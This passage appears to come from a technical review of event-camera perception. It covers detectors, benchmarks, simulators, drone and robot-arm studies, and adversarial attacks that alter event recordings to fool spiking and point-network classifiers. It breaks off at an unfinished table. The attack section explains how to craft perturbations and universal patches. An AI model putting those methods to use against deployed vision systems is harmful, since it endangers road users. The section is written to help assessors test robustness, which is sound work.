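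The memory in this detector is not an LSTM but a close relative of a state-space model, which updates its stored state by a simpler rule. Zubić, Hao and Scaramuzza (2026), in *Compact SSM Hidden States for Accurate and Efficient Event-Based Vision*, use this one for a detector that combines events with colour images:

new state = a · old state + (1 − a) · new evidence, where a = exp(−elapsed time / decay time)

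One network starts training with memory decay times of 10, 50, 250 and 1,000 milliseconds. After 50 milliseconds, the part of the memory with a 50-millisecond decay time keeps 37 percent of its old content, and the part with a 1,000-millisecond decay time keeps 95 percent, so the first follows fast changes while the second retains context. Because the decay formula includes elapsed time, some of these models can switch to time windows of another length without retraining.

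The simple rule also lets a computer calculate many time steps in parallel during training. Earlier detectors carried their memory through a whole recording, but training adjusted it over only about one second. Xiang and colleagues trained theirs over complete 60-second recordings. They also compared update rules and found that faint objects were detected better when the memory could erase an old entry before writing a new one. AP for these objects was 46.0 with a rule that only adds, 49.6 with one that also forgets selectively, and about 52 with one that overwrites. A memory that retains a car for several seconds while it produces no events might also prolong the effect of false events, but these accuracy tests do not measure that effect.

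Point networks apply the same small calculation to every event and then pool the results, for instance by taking the largest value of each feature. Graph networks first link events that are close in space and time, then pass information along the links. If the rule in the six-event example is "at most one pixel and 2 milliseconds apart", events 1 to 5 form a chain along the path of the front edge, and event 6 has no links. When another event arrives, the network recalculates only the part of the graph near it, so it can update its answer without waiting for a window to fill. The event-processing half of Gehrig and Scaramuzza's hybrid car system, called DAGR, works this way. Li and colleagues report that graph detectors are often less accurate than those that read grids. Zubić and colleagues add that the speed of graph detectors doesn't help if the application needs a result only once per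 window.

*Integer-Valued Training and Spike-Driven Inference Spiking Neural Network* (Luo, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents SpikeYOLO, which adapts a popular image detector to spiking neurons. A neuron that can output only 0 or 1 rounds its internal total very coarsely, which makes detection worse because the position of a box requires finer values. During training, SpikeYOLO's neurons therefore output whole numbers up to a set limit. When the trained network runs, it replaces an output of 2, for example, with two separate pulses, which gives the same sum in the next layer and needs only additions.

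On driving data, SpikeYOLO reached 40.4 mAP, slightly above the 39.7 of a non-spiking version of the same network, with less than a fifth of the estimated energy. The estimate comes from counting operations and multiplying by a standard energy value for each, not from measuring a chip. *Sequence-SOD* (2026), which makes a similar estimate for another spiking detector, notes that such savings require neuromorphic hardware. SpikeYOLO discards most of the sensor's timing information. It splits the 2.5 seconds of events before each label into slices, and its best result used four slices of 625 milliseconds. A car at 60 km/h travels more than 10 metres during one slice.

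### Accuracy on driving recordings

Researchers compare detectors mainly on two datasets recorded from cars. Gen1 contains 39 hours at 304 by 240 pixels, with about 255,000 boxes around cars and pedestrians. The 1-megapixel dataset, or 1Mpx, contains more than 14 hours at 1280 by 720 pixels, with three classes of object. LRDet-B, by Xiang and colleagues, has the best results on both. Ev-DTAD and EvRT-DETR likewise add a memory to a detector with fixed weights, and S5-ViT is RVT with state-space layers in place of the LSTM. SMamba also takes grids as input but skips positions with little information. SSLA updates an attention network event by event. The table gives the mAP on the test recordings reported by Xiang and colleagues, Zubić and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, and *Sequence-SOD*.

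| Detector | Type | Gen1 | 1Mpx |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRDet-B | Grid with memory | 53.9 | 52.9 |
| Ev-DTAD-B | Grid with memory | 53.5 | 50.6 |
| EvRT-DETR-B | Grid with memory | 52.7 | 50.1 |
| SMamba | Grid with memory | 50.4 | 49.3 |
| S5-ViT-B | Grid with memory | 47.4 | 47.2 |
| RVT-B | Grid with memory | 47.2 | 47.4 |
| SpikeYOLO | Spiking | 40.4 | – |
| Zubić and colleagues, medium size | Grid without memory | 39.7 | – |
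| SSLA-L | Event by event | 37.5 | – |
| DAGR-L, events only | Graph | 32.1 | – |
| Sequence-SOD | Spiking | 26.9 | – |

These averages combine classes with very different scores. *Sequence-SOD* scored 37.9 for cars but only 15.9 for pedestrians. The usual Gen1 test also ignores every box with a side of 10 pixels or less or a diagonal of 30 pixels or less, so distant pedestrians do not count. Labels are at least 250 milliseconds apart, so a detector could lose someone for 200 milliseconds between two labels without affecting its score. On 1Mpx, Xiang and colleagues halved the resolution to 640 by 360, as EvRT-DETR had done. The scores also do not carry over to other settings. On eTraM, a collection of traffic scenes from a fixed camera, LRDet-B scored only 34.7, behind Ev-DTAD at 35.6.

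Comparisons of computation need even more care. Zubić and colleagues list 0.08 million operations per event for their medium detector on Gen1 and 2,400 million for SMamba, but the two figures don't seem comparable. They divided the operations in one pass through their network by the 49,291 events in an average packet, while SMamba's figure appears to be for a complete pass. A complete pass through their network takes about 3,900 million operations. Their advantage over true event-by-event methods, such as SSLA, is easier to defend because those methods do run computations for each event.

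The same study tested the value of polarity, the direction of each brightness change. Blanking it out in both training and testing lowered mAP on Gen1 by only 1.6 points, which suggests that this detector relied mostly on where and when events occurred.

### Real scenes and moving pictures

Security studies need many labeled recordings, and most use a few public datasets that are much simpler than road scenes. DVS128 Gesture records 29 people making 11 kinds of hand and arm gestures in front of a fixed camera. Three other common datasets were made from still pictures shown on a monitor. For N-MNIST (handwritten digits) and N-Caltech101 (101 kinds of object), researchers tilted the sensor through the same three short movements for each picture. For CIFAR10-DVS (ten kinds of animal and vehicle), they kept the sensor still and moved the picture on the screen.

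Real sensors made all these recordings, so the noise and the differences between pixels are genuine, but the motion is artificial. Every digit moves the same way, so a model can't use the movement to tell digits apart and must rely almost entirely on the shape of the edges. Nothing passes in front of anything else, near objects do not move faster than far ones, and no part of the picture moves on its own.

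Accuracy figures suggest that N-MNIST, N-Caltech101 and DVS128 Gesture do not require precise timing. On N-MNIST, one method based on count images reaches 99.7 percent in the comparison by Ren and colleagues, the same as the best method based on point clouds. On N-Caltech101, Zubić and colleagues classified recordings slightly better with five time bins than with ten. Even for gestures, a representation that only records whether each pixel produced any event in each of a series of short intervals scored 99.58 percent on DVS128 Gesture, ahead of the best point-cloud method at 99.20 percent. The methods also differ in their networks and training, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of timing.

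If a study finds that shifting N-MNIST events in time does little harm, this may therefore show only that recognising digits does not depend on timing. The uniform motion could also make defences look better than they are, because unusual timing is much easier to detect when all clean recordings follow the same three movements than when they contain pedestrians, rain and flickering lamps that all differ. Most of these datasets also require only one label per recording, whereas a car must find several objects and their positions. Attack success rates on them can show that an attack works in principle and allow a fair comparison between attacks, but they do not measure how often a car would miss a pedestrian. Gen1 is a closer test of that.

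### Simulated events

Labelled event recordings are scarce, so developers also use ordinary images, for example by starting with a network already trained on them. In tests by Zubić and colleagues, starting from random weights instead lowered mAP on Gen1 by 7 points, while weights learned from colour photographs worked about as well as weights learned from events.

Software can also turn existing video into events. The v2e program first interpolates extra frames, then takes the logarithm of each pixel's brightness and slows its changes to imitate how an event camera's pixels respond in dim light. It emits an event each time the result changes by a threshold that varies from pixel to pixel, and it adds noise. A related program, DVS-Voltmeter, models the voltages in the sensor's circuit more closely, according to *Event-based solutions for human-centered applications* (Adra, Melcarne and colleagues,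 2025).

No simulator can restore what the video camera missed. If the brightness at a pixel doubles between two frames of a 30-frame-per-second video, a threshold of 0.2 implies three ON events, but their times within the 33-millisecond gap are a guess. If the light jumped in the first millisecond, the simulated events come too late and too far apart. A flash that starts and ends between two frames produces no events. Areas that are plain white in the video also produce none, although a real event camera could have recorded changes there. Adra and colleagues consider the loss of fine timing the most serious drawback. They add that simulators often fail to reproduce the noise of real sensors, which makes it harder for models trained on simulated events to work on real ones.

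*Chiba University method cuts event camera simulation time by up to two-thirds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method from Chiba University and two partner universities that calculates events from virtual 3D scenes instead of from video. It uses path tracing, which computes brightness accurately but slowly by following light through the scene. The researchers' reference version needed 20,480 images to cover a tenth of a second at the time resolution of an event camera. The new method starts with 20 moments, about 5 milliseconds apart. Where an event may have occurred between two of them, it computes the brightness halfway, finds which half contains the threshold crossing, and repeats. Ten halvings would narrow 5 milliseconds to about 5 microseconds. A statistical test ends the search early in intervals where an event is unlikely.

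In the best case, this took a third of the computing time of a simpler path-tracing method. The researchers tested it on three scenes and showed that its events agreed with those from their own dense simulation, but they did not compare either with events from a real camera. A developer who trains a model on such events still has to test it on recordings from the intended sensor, made with the thresholds and filters the sensor will use on the road.

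## Judging whether events help cars and robots

The scores in the last section compare event detectors with one another, but a developer also has to decide whether event data adds enough to an ordinary camera's images to justify a second sensor. For cars, the best-known evidence is Gehrig and Scaramuzza's 2024 driving study in *Nature*. Robotics has more tests on working hardware, although most are small.

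### Filling the gap between two images

The study paired a colour camera running at 20 frames per second with an event camera mounted 4.5 centimetres away. In the 50 milliseconds between colour images, the detector, DAGR, uses events to update its results.

When an image arrives, a conventional convolutional network detects the objects in it and stores its intermediate results. The graph network described in the last section then adds each later event to its graph, linking it to at most 16 earlier ones. It also attaches the image results stored for that position to the event, so an event on the edge of a car carries information about how the car looked in the last image. DAGR adds the graph network's output to the image detector's output as a correction, so the detections don't change if no events arrive.

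DAGR recomputes only the stored results that a new event changes. An early pooling step keeps only the largest values in each cell of the image, which often stops the change from spreading. In 73 percent of updates, the new event neither exceeded the stored maximum nor noticeably shifted the cell's average position, so the later layers had nothing to update. Per event, DAGR needed about 0.03 percent of the computation of its closest rival, which feeds the image and a grid of event counts into one network.

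The test used recordings from a car. A tracking program made the labels from the colour images, and people checked them. The table shows mAP at the moment an image was taken and 50 milliseconds later, for objects present in both that image and the next.

| Detector | At the image | 50 ms later |
|---|---|---|
| Images only, boxes held still | 43.5 | 32.7 |
| Images only, boxes moved on in a straight line | 43.5 | 37.1 |
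| Image and event grid in one network | 34.7 | 42.2 |
| DAGR | 43.5 | 44.2 |

Extrapolating the boxes in a straight line requires no extra sensor, so the fairest measure of what events add is the improvement over that method, from 37.1 to 44.2, or about 7 points. Most of the gain comes from better-placed boxes. A box that lags behind a moving car fails the stricter overlap thresholds even though the detector found the car.

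Objects that appear or disappear between two images are more like a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. They make up 8 percent of the objects in the recordings. On these, DAGR scored 37.2 and the image detector with straight-line motion scored 33.8, so the gain was only about half as large.

On the full test set, DAGR scored 41.9 after 50 milliseconds and its grid-based rival scored 40.2, but DAGR had a larger image network. With an image network of the same size, DAGR scored 37.6, so its main advantages over this rival are that it needs less computation per event and works throughout the gap.

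### What the figure of 5,000 frames per second means

Perceptual latency is the time between a change in the scene and its readout from the sensor, before any computation. Gehrig and Scaramuzza give a perceptual latency of 0.2 milliseconds for their pair of cameras, the same as the time between images from a camera running at 5,000 frames per second.

The DAGR paper estimated the accuracy of the car cameras in its comparison, and of a camera at 5,000 frames per second, from how fast detections from its own images went out of date. It did not film the road with any of these cameras. By this estimate, a camera at 30 frames per second loses 6.9 points by the end of the gap between images, and one at 120 frames per second loses only 0.7. DAGR scored 2.6 points more than a 45-frame camera with 4 percent more data, and 0.2 points more than a 120-frame camera with 41 percent of the data. The advantage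 of events over a fast frame camera is therefore almost entirely that they produce less data.

That amount depends on the counting method. The study gives 64.9 megabits per second for the pair and 62.3 for the 45-frame camera. If the unit is actually megabytes, the second figure matches 640 by 480 pixels with three 12-bit colour values each, sent 45 times a second. Many colour sensors send only one value per pixel, and software fills in the other two. Counting only that one value would cut the frame camera's data by two-thirds and leave the event data unchanged, which could reverse the result. The event data also grows with motion, so a developer would need to repeat the calculation for the intended sensors and roads.

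Computing takes much longer than 0.2 milliseconds. The fastest version of DAGR took 9.6 milliseconds to run, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 16 centimetres. Sending events from the sensor to the computer can add up to 6 milliseconds in quiet scenes. Although DAGR needs thousands of times fewer operations per event, handling events individually made the program only 3.7 times faster, partly because the software it uses is designed for large batches. In *Event Camera Technology*, a University College London case study, Wallis states that the pair needs only the data transfer and computing power of a 45-frame-per-second camera, but the *Nature* study supports this only for data transfer.

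Even so, the pair is faster by a rough estimate. A camera running at 45 frames per second can leave a gap of 22 milliseconds between frames, and the image network needs another 12.7 milliseconds, for a total of about 35 milliseconds. The event route takes about 16 milliseconds in the worst case.

Gehrig and Scaramuzza ran the detector on recordings, so no car braked or steered in response to its detections, and transmission delays had no effect. They also tested images and events that were misaligned in time, and an offset of up to 20 milliseconds lowered the score by at most 0.5 points. This is reassuring for anyone who has to synchronise two sensors, but it also suggests that the benchmark does not require timing anywhere near a microsecond.

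*Bend the Clock* (2026) reports that modern event detectors still need tens of milliseconds from input to output. Ordinary tests don't account for this delay because they compare each result with where the object was when the events ended, rather than where it is when the result becomes available, as a streaming test does. The study's detector, ChronoFuse, learns to predict that later position. It recovered 71 percent of the accuracy lost to delay on the 1Mpx driving recordings and 90.8 percent on recordings of drones, and added 0.84 milliseconds of computing time. A prediction can still fail when a pedestrian suddenly changes direction, which is when a fast response matters most.

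Special hardware can shorten computation time. *Prepare for Warp Speed* (2025) cites a method that estimates depth in less than 0.5 milliseconds on Intel's Loihi 2, a neuromorphic chip (one built to run spiking networks). It also cites a method that estimates optical flow in tens of microseconds. Neither task involves recognising objects, so the results may not carry over to detecting pedestrians.

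### Drones that dodge, land and avoid trees

Drones need to react fast and can carry little weight, so researchers have often used them to test event cameras. In *Dynamic obstacle avoidance for quadrotors with event cameras*, Falanga, Kleber and Scaramuzza (2020) had a four-rotor drone dodge objects thrown at it. Their method used the timing of events to separate moving objects from the static background. The drone reacted in 3.5 milliseconds, while other autonomous drones at the time took tens of milliseconds. An object thrown at 10 metres per second travels 3.5 centimetres in 3.5 milliseconds and 30 centimetres in 30 milliseconds.

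Trees are harder for a drone with an event camera to avoid than thrown objects, because the drone's forward motion produces events all over the image and the tree it is about to hit doesn't stand out. *Monocular Event-Based Vision for Obstacle Avoidance with a Quadrotor* (2024) gives this as the reason earlier work concentrated on moving objects. The researchers trained a network in simulation to estimate depth from events, which helped it learn to produce steering commands. Two different drones, each with a single event camera, then avoided trees and tree-like objects indoors and outdoors.

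Paredes-Vallés, Hagenaars and colleagues (2023), in *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight*, wanted to save energy as well as time. Their 1-kilogram drone carried an event camera pointing at the floor. Four copies of a small spiking network, one for each corner of the image, estimated how the floor moved, and a simple control layer turned the four estimates into commands. The four copies had 28,800 neurons in total and ran about 200 times a second on Intel's first Loihi chip. The drone could hover, land and fly sideways without external positioning.

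The study reports that Loihi used 27 microjoules for each run of the network on a recording of fast motion. A small graphics computer, the Jetson Nano, needed about 2,800 times as much. Both figures count only the power drawn above idle. With idle power included, the published measurements give about 3.5 millijoules for Loihi and 120 for the Jetson, about 35 times as much. Including idle power is somewhat unfair to Loihi, because the test board held 32 chips and the drone carried two. However, the Jetson is poorly suited to simulating spiking networks, and the benchmark left out the work of getting events into the chip, which limited the speed in flight.

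The system that achieved these savings was less accurate and performed a narrow task. The spiking network's motion error on Loihi was 50 percent higher than that of the best ordinary network in the comparison. The system assumed a flat, static floor, and its learned controller could not reach the fastest sideways speed. With a hand-tuned controller, the drone landed successfully under flickering lamps, even though the flicker greatly increased the number of events. It could not land properly in the darkest setting, where the camera produced almost no events.

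More recent flights are much faster. In *Approximate Imitation Learning for Event-based Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments* (2026), a drone with one event camera completed all five of its indoor courses, which had up to ten cylindrical obstacles, and reached 9.8 metres per second. A motion-capture system in the room supplied its position and speed, which a drone outdoors would have to estimate. A version that relied on vision alone performed worse. The researchers did not fly the weaker competing methods because crashes at that speed are expensive, so the real flights do not show how much better this method is.

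*An End-to-end Flight Control Network for High-speed UAV Obstacle Avoidance* (Shang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared sensors, but only in simulation. Its network combined events with images from a depth camera, which measures distance but blurs at high speed. At 17 metres per second, this network succeeded in 70 to 80 percent of flights and beat networks using either sensor alone by 10 to 20 percent.

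A drone with a low-power event sensor can still be inefficient because its onboard computer may draw far more power. Brady, Schang and colleagues (2025), in *E-CHUM*, a survey of event cameras for monitoring cities, cite about 10 milliwatts for a typical sensor chip. According to *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026), the onboard computers in most earlier event-based flights typically draw 10 watts or more, about a thousand times as much as the sensor and ten times what the smallest drones can supply.

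### Robot arms in poor light

Event cameras have shown their clearest recent gains on robot arms working in dim light. The two studies below used vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. These models learn mostly from well-lit images, and their performance can collapse when the image is dark.

*Event-VLA* (2026) added an event camera to a real robot arm that already had two ordinary cameras. The researchers recorded 80 demonstrations of four tasks, then ran each task ten times in each of three lighting conditions. The table gives the share of the 40 attempts in each condition that succeeded. The first two models use only images.

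| Model | Normal light | Low light | Near darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 75% | 55% | 15% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 70% | 57.5% | 12.5% |
| Event-VLA | 72.5% | 70% | 52.5% |

In normal light, Event-VLA had one fewer success than π0, which is not a meaningful difference. In near darkness, it succeeded 21 times and π0 6 times, which is unlikely to be chance. In low light, Event-VLA succeeded 28 times and the better image model 23 times, but this difference is less certain because there were so few attempts.

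*E-VLA* (2026) found an even larger effect when the arm had to pick up an object and place it elsewhere at 20 lux, about the light of a dim corridor. With images alone, it never succeeded. Drawing the events on top of the image raised success to 60 percent without adding parameters, and a small trained module raised it to 90 percent. Events helped less against severe motion blur, which the researchers imitated with the equivalent of a one-second exposure. Success rose from 0 to between 20 and 25 percent at the same task, and from 5 to 32.5 percent at sorting.

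A factory can often solve this problem more cheaply with a lamp. Events are more useful where the robot cannot control the light, or where one part of the scene is very bright and another very dark. In both studies, events supplement the images from ordinary cameras rather than replace them.

### Shapes behind fog

Fog scatters light travelling from an object to the lens, which spreads a pale haze over an ordinary image. In October, Brown University (2026) announced a system that recovers moving shapes through this haze. The haze changes much more slowly than the moving object, so most events come from light that has interacted with the object. These events still form a shapeless cloud, so a trained spiking network reconstructs the object's outline and tracks its position.

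The researchers projected moving letters, numbers and silhouettes of birds through a fog chamber or a tank of cloudy water. The best result was a structural similarity of 96 percent between the reconstructions and the hidden targets. Structural similarity compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures.

According to Brown University, the object must move relative to the camera, the system recovers only a silhouette, and the sensor loses sensitivity in very dim light. The problem would be harder in a car than in the laboratory, because the car's own motion makes the road and everything beside it produce events too. A network trained to reconstruct letters and birds might also turn an unfamiliar shape into a familiar one, which would be dangerous on a road. The work shows that events can carry usable information through dense fog, but a driving system would need tests with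 real obstacles at the distances found on roads.

### The case against events, and the replies

An event camera misses stationary objects when it is also stationary, and it doesn't record colour or most surface texture. Gehrig and Scaramuzza give the lack of colour and texture as one reason why event detectors are less accurate than image detectors. In their tests on a set of recordings used during development, the graph network scored 14.0 mAP with events alone and 37.3 with both events and images. Events alone are therefore a poor basis for detecting road users, at least with this network.

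The usual reply is to pair events with frames, as DAGR does. This answers most of the objection, but both sensors still fail if a pedestrian stands still in front of a waiting car at night and the image is too dark to use. A memory of earlier events helps only if the pedestrian moved within view beforehand.

Radar and lidar are better suited to that case. Radar sends out radio waves, lidar sends out laser light, and both measure what returns, so they do not depend on street lighting or movement. Gehrig and Scaramuzza suggest adding lidar to their system.

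Rapid motion causes the opposite problem. The data rate peaks just when the vehicle most needs a quick answer, and the readout may overflow. A detector may not need all the events. When Gehrig and Scaramuzza narrowed DAGR's first pooling layer so that only 21 percent of events passed it, the event-only score on Gen1 fell by just over a point, to 30.6. But this does not prevent losses at the readout, because the sensor and cable still have to carry all the events before the network can discard any.

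*Experimental Comparison between Event and Global Shutter Cameras* describes a test that a robotics group ran after finding its practical experience with event cameras "inferior to that expected". The group filmed markers on a rotating disk with both event cameras and global-shutter cameras, which expose all their pixels at the same moment. Developers could easily repeat the experiment to check a sensor at the speeds and light levels of their application before building a model around it.

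Other sensors also keep improving. By the *Nature* study's own estimate, a frame camera at 120 frames per second comes within 0.2 points of DAGR, and it works with standard software and much larger collections of labelled images. *Threat-Aware UAV Dodging of Human-Thrown Projectiles with an RGB-D Camera* (2025) uses a colour-and-depth camera to dodge thrown objects, the classic demonstration for event cameras.

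Together, the experiments support using events as a second input where light is poor, motion is fast or data capacity is limited. In good light with a fast frame camera, the measured benefit is small.

### Use in production vehicles and robots

Carmakers are signing contracts for radar and lidar, which compete with event cameras. *Hirain, Arbe land imaging radar contract for level 3 driving* (Vimal, 2026) reports a radar order covering several brands of one car group. The radar is for level 3 driving, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver must take over when asked. *Valeo secures radar contract from North American EV maker* (Vimal, 2026) describes a similar order from an electric-car manufacturer. *Innoviz to develop LiDAR-based perception stack for highway driving* (Leggett, 2026) reports a lidar agreement with one of the ten largest carmakers for motorway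 driving.

The evidence suggests that event cameras are still in trials. Brady and colleagues describe tests on real roads, including pedestrian detection and night driving. *Hardware, Algorithms, and Applications of the Neuromorphic Vision Sensor*, a 2025 review, treats driver assistance as a future use of event cameras, and Wallis writes that driver-assistance systems currently rely on image-based cameras. None of these sources is a manufacturer's parts list, so it remains unclear whether any production car or robot contained an event camera by late 2026.

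A developer who hears that a sensor is "used in cars" should ask which car models use it and for what. Brady and colleagues list driver monitoring among the uses under study, and watching a seated driver from a short distance is much easier than finding pedestrians in the rain.

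## Testing a model against altered event recordings

The accuracy figures so far come from unaltered recordings. To test how a model handles tampering, an assessor alters recordings and counts the model's errors. The standard methods for altering inputs were designed for ordinary images and fail on events, so researchers have developed others. The six main studies use white-box attacks that change the recorded events rather than the scene in front of the camera. The models tested are all classifiers, and the recordings are the simple digits, pictures and gestures described earlier, not road scenes.

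### Why attacks on images fail on events

An attack on an image usually makes each pixel slightly brighter or darker, whichever increases the model's error, often by no more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and keeps the total change within a limit.

An event cannot change slightly, because a pixel either emitted it or did not. If a count image shows one ON event at a pixel and an attack raises the value to 1.03, no recording can match it, and rounding back to 1 undoes the change. Most cells of an event grid are also empty, so a small change to every cell would fill the background with activity.

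A voxel grid contains fractions, but it has the same problem. Each event adds exactly +1 or −1, shared between two time bins, so the bins at any pixel add up to a whole number. At pixel 1 in the earlier example, they add up to 1.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 1, which is two ON events minus one OFF event. An image attack that adds 0.02 to each of the three bins raises the sum to 1.06, which no set of events can produce.

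Lee and Myung (*Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event-based Data*, 2022) criticize the 2021 study DVS-Attacks for altering grids that nobody can turn back into events. Yao, Zhao and Gu (*Exploring Vulnerabilities in Spiking Neural Networks*, 2024) add that the software in a finished product often does the conversion itself and accepts only raw events. Even an attacker who knows the whole model then has nowhere to insert an altered grid.

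When Yao and colleagues allowed fractional events, their attack on one spiking network succeeded on every N-MNIST recording they tried, but it succeeded on only 53 percent when they used whole events. A test that alters the grid freely can therefore make a model look much more vulnerable than it is.

### A stand-in for the missing derivative

Spiking networks add another obstacle. To choose a change, an attacker needs the derivative, the rate at which the error changes when the input changes slightly. A spiking neuron outputs only 0 or 1. The neuron in the first section had a total of 0.76 after two pulses, below its threshold of 1. Raising that total to 0.77 leaves the output at 0, so the derivative is zero. It is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the output jumps and no derivative exists, so the attacker can't use it to find which event to change.

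Developers face the same problem in training, and they solve it with a surrogate gradient. The neuron still outputs 0 or 1 when the network runs. Only in the backward calculation, which traces the error back to each input, does the software replace the missing derivative with a smooth curve or simple shape centred on the threshold. One common choice is a triangle:

surrogate(u) = max(0, w − |u − θ|) / w²

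Here u is the neuron's total, θ is its threshold and w is half the width of the triangle. With θ = 1 and w = 1, a total of 0.76 gives a value of 0.76, so the calculation treats the neuron as close to firing. With w = 0.2, the same total gives 0 and the neuron drops out of the calculation. Most derivatives are zero if the curve is too narrow, but if it is too wide, many neurons get a derivative that does not reflect what a real change would do.

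The finished model does not contain the surrogate. A chip needs only the weights and the rule for firing, so an attacker who obtains the device still has to choose a curve. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) derives one from the model itself:

surrogate(u) = exp(−(u − θ)² / (2σ²)) / (σ√(2π))

This is a bell curve whose width σ is the spread of the neurons' totals while the network runs, so it includes more neurons when the totals vary more. The final version moves the peak slightly above the threshold, because most totals lie below the threshold and would otherwise dominate the calculation.

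### Choosing which events to change

Time is the only part of an event that an attacker can change by small amounts, and Lee and Myung start by altering it. They used PGD to shift timestamps and attack an ordinary, non-spiking network that read a grid similar to a voxel grid. They allowed shifts of up to 10 percent of the recording's length for grids with ten time bins and up to 20 percent for grids with five or one. In a 300-millisecond recording, these limits are 30 and 60 milliseconds, which are very large for a sensor with microsecond timestamps, although Lee and Myung judge the altered grids to look almost unchanged.

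A pixel without events has no timestamp to shift, so Lee and Myung add "null events", placeholders with a time of zero that contribute nothing to the grid. The attack calculates where a later time would increase the error most, turns the placeholders there into real events, and adjusts their times. Adding events alone fooled the networks in 12 to 63 percent of cases, and shifting times alone did so in 94 to 98 percent. Combining the two fooled them in 97.95 percent of cases on N-Caltech101, averaged over seven versions of the input grid. When the attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong answer, it succeeded in about 71 percent of cases on average.

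Büchel, Lenz and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision*, attacked spiking networks by adding and removing events. They divided each recording into short time bins and allowed at most one event per cell, so every cell contained 0 or 1. Their method, SpikeFool, adapts an image attack that looks for the nearest input the model would classify differently, then changes as few values as possible to reach it. SpikeFool rounds the result to whole events after each step. It mostly adds events. On N-MNIST, it added an average of 214 per recording and removed fewer than eight. It often placed the added events in small patches, and Büchel and colleagues think this is because the networks already tolerate scattered noise.

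Yao and colleagues work with the raw events instead of time bins. They assign each possible event three probabilities, for ON, OFF and absent. The attack draws a complete recording from these probabilities, runs the model on it, and adjusts the probabilities to push the model towards a chosen wrong answer. The attacker can therefore adjust continuous numbers while the model still receives whole events. A recording has too many possible positions and microseconds to search, so they consider only events from the original and from a second recording of the wrong class. A penalty on changes keeps the result close to the original.

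The time bins can also change while a device is in use, for example to save energy. An alteration calculated for one setting may then fail at another. *Raw Event-Based Adversarial Attacks for Spiking Neural Networks with Configurable Latencies* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by sampling latencies at random while optimising the raw events. The paper reports higher success rates than earlier methods across latencies on N-MNIST, CIFAR10-DVS, N-Caltech101 and DVS128 Gesture. An assessor of an adjustable system should likewise test every setting the system can use, because passing at one setting does not show that it will pass at the others.

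The sparse dynamic attack, from the 2025 study that introduced the bell-shaped surrogate, is designed to change as little of the recording as possible. It uses the surrogate only to shortlist cells, then flips each one and measures the change in error, which shows the real effect of a whole event. Once the model gives a wrong answer, the attack restores the least useful cells for as long as the answer stays wrong.

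Point networks read the events as a list of coordinates, so an attacker can calculate directly how moving an event affects the error. *Generating Adversarial Events* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called MA-ADV, which shifts existing events in space and time. It averages each shift with those of neighbouring events, so that events belonging to the same movement shift together, and it searches for the smallest total shift that still works. MA-ADV succeeded on 100 percent of recordings for all nine combinations of three networks and three datasets. An existing attack on 3D point clouds already exceeded 99.7 percent on all nine, so the improvement is that MA-ADV moves the events less. For the most resistant network, the average distance on DVS128 Gesture was 19 percent shorter than with the existing attack.

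These distances have no stated physical unit, so a reader cannot convert them into pixels and microseconds. The method also treats positions as continuous numbers and does not round them to whole pixels. A camera cannot record an event at position 41.3, and rounding could lower the success rate.

### From simulation to a chip

Attackers calculate their changes to a recording on a simulated network with fixed time steps. A neuromorphic chip has no such steps, stores its weights less precisely and may drop events when too many arrive. Any of these differences could make a finely calculated attack fail, so Büchel and colleagues tested theirs on Speck2b, a commercial vision chip from SynSense. They sent the chip 777 altered gesture recordings, each 200 milliseconds long.

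On the chip, the attack succeeded on 88.05 percent of the recordings that the network had originally classified correctly, compared with 93.28 percent in simulation. The successful alterations added a median of 903 events, or 9.3 percent. The differences between simulation and chip therefore gave little protection. The finer time resolution gave more, since the same method had succeeded on nearly all gestures when the simulation used 20 time bins instead of 100.

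Büchel and colleagues also computed patches, fixed groups of events meant to make the network give a chosen answer for any recording. With a patch, the network assigned 77 percent of recordings from other classes to the chosen class in simulation and 68 percent on the chip, averaged over the 11 gesture classes. The success rate varied widely between classes. For "arm roll", it fell from 64 percent in simulation to 5 percent on the chip, which failed to process all the events.

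Any test should include random changes of the same size as the attack for comparison. In simulation, random events made the network answer "right hand wave" 81 percent of the time and "left hand wave" 77 percent, but they never produced the answers for four other classes. A high success rate for one answer may therefore show only that the model gives that answer whenever its input contains many events, which is useful to know but isn't evidence of a well-designed attack.

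### Who could alter the stream

In all these experiments, the attacker can write events into the recording before it reaches the model. The sparse dynamic attack changes frames of zeros and ones, so the attacker must either access the frames inside the system or write events that produce the altered frames. Yao et al. and Du et al. assume access only to the raw events, which is more realistic for a system that hides its conversion step.

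Live attacks are also limited by the time needed to compute the alterations. SpikeFool took a median of about 2.4 seconds to alter a gesture recording of 0.2 seconds, and 12 to 25 seconds for an N-MNIST recording of 0.3 seconds. *Timestep Compressed Attack on Spiking Neural Networks through Timestep Level Backpropagation* (2026) describes current gradient-based attacks on spiking networks as too slow for practical real-time use and proposes a faster method. Patches avoid the delay because the attacker prepares them in advance. Büchel and colleagues suggest that a light source in the camera's view could deliver a patch, but they inserted theirs into recorded data.

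An attacker who controls a car's live event stream also has simpler options, such as deleting all the events a pedestrian produces. A small, calculated change is worth the effort mainly if the system checks for obvious tampering. Stored recordings are a more plausible target. Someone might alter files being sent to a server for analysis, or the recordings a buyer uses to test a model. The attacker then has plenty of time, and a person who replays the files may not notice the changes.

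An attack's success can also depend on how much the attacker knows about the model. Lee and Myung took recordings altered to fool one network and tested them on networks with different input grids. Recordings altered for grids with ten time bins fooled a single-bin network less than 1 percent of the time, because the single bin merges events that the attack had moved between bins. Recordings altered for the single-bin network fooled the ten-bin networks 28 to 47 percent of the time. An attacker who does not know the input representation may therefore fail, although these recordings were not designed to fool several models at once. An assessor can test for both informed and uninformed attackers by first using full knowledge of the model and then using attacks calculated on a substitute model.

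### Setting an event budget and a measure

The event budget is the amount of change a test allows. The table lists the main results, the amount of change that produced each, and whether the attack was meant to cause any wrong answer or a specific one.

| Attack | Recordings | Wrong answer | Success rate | Amount of change |
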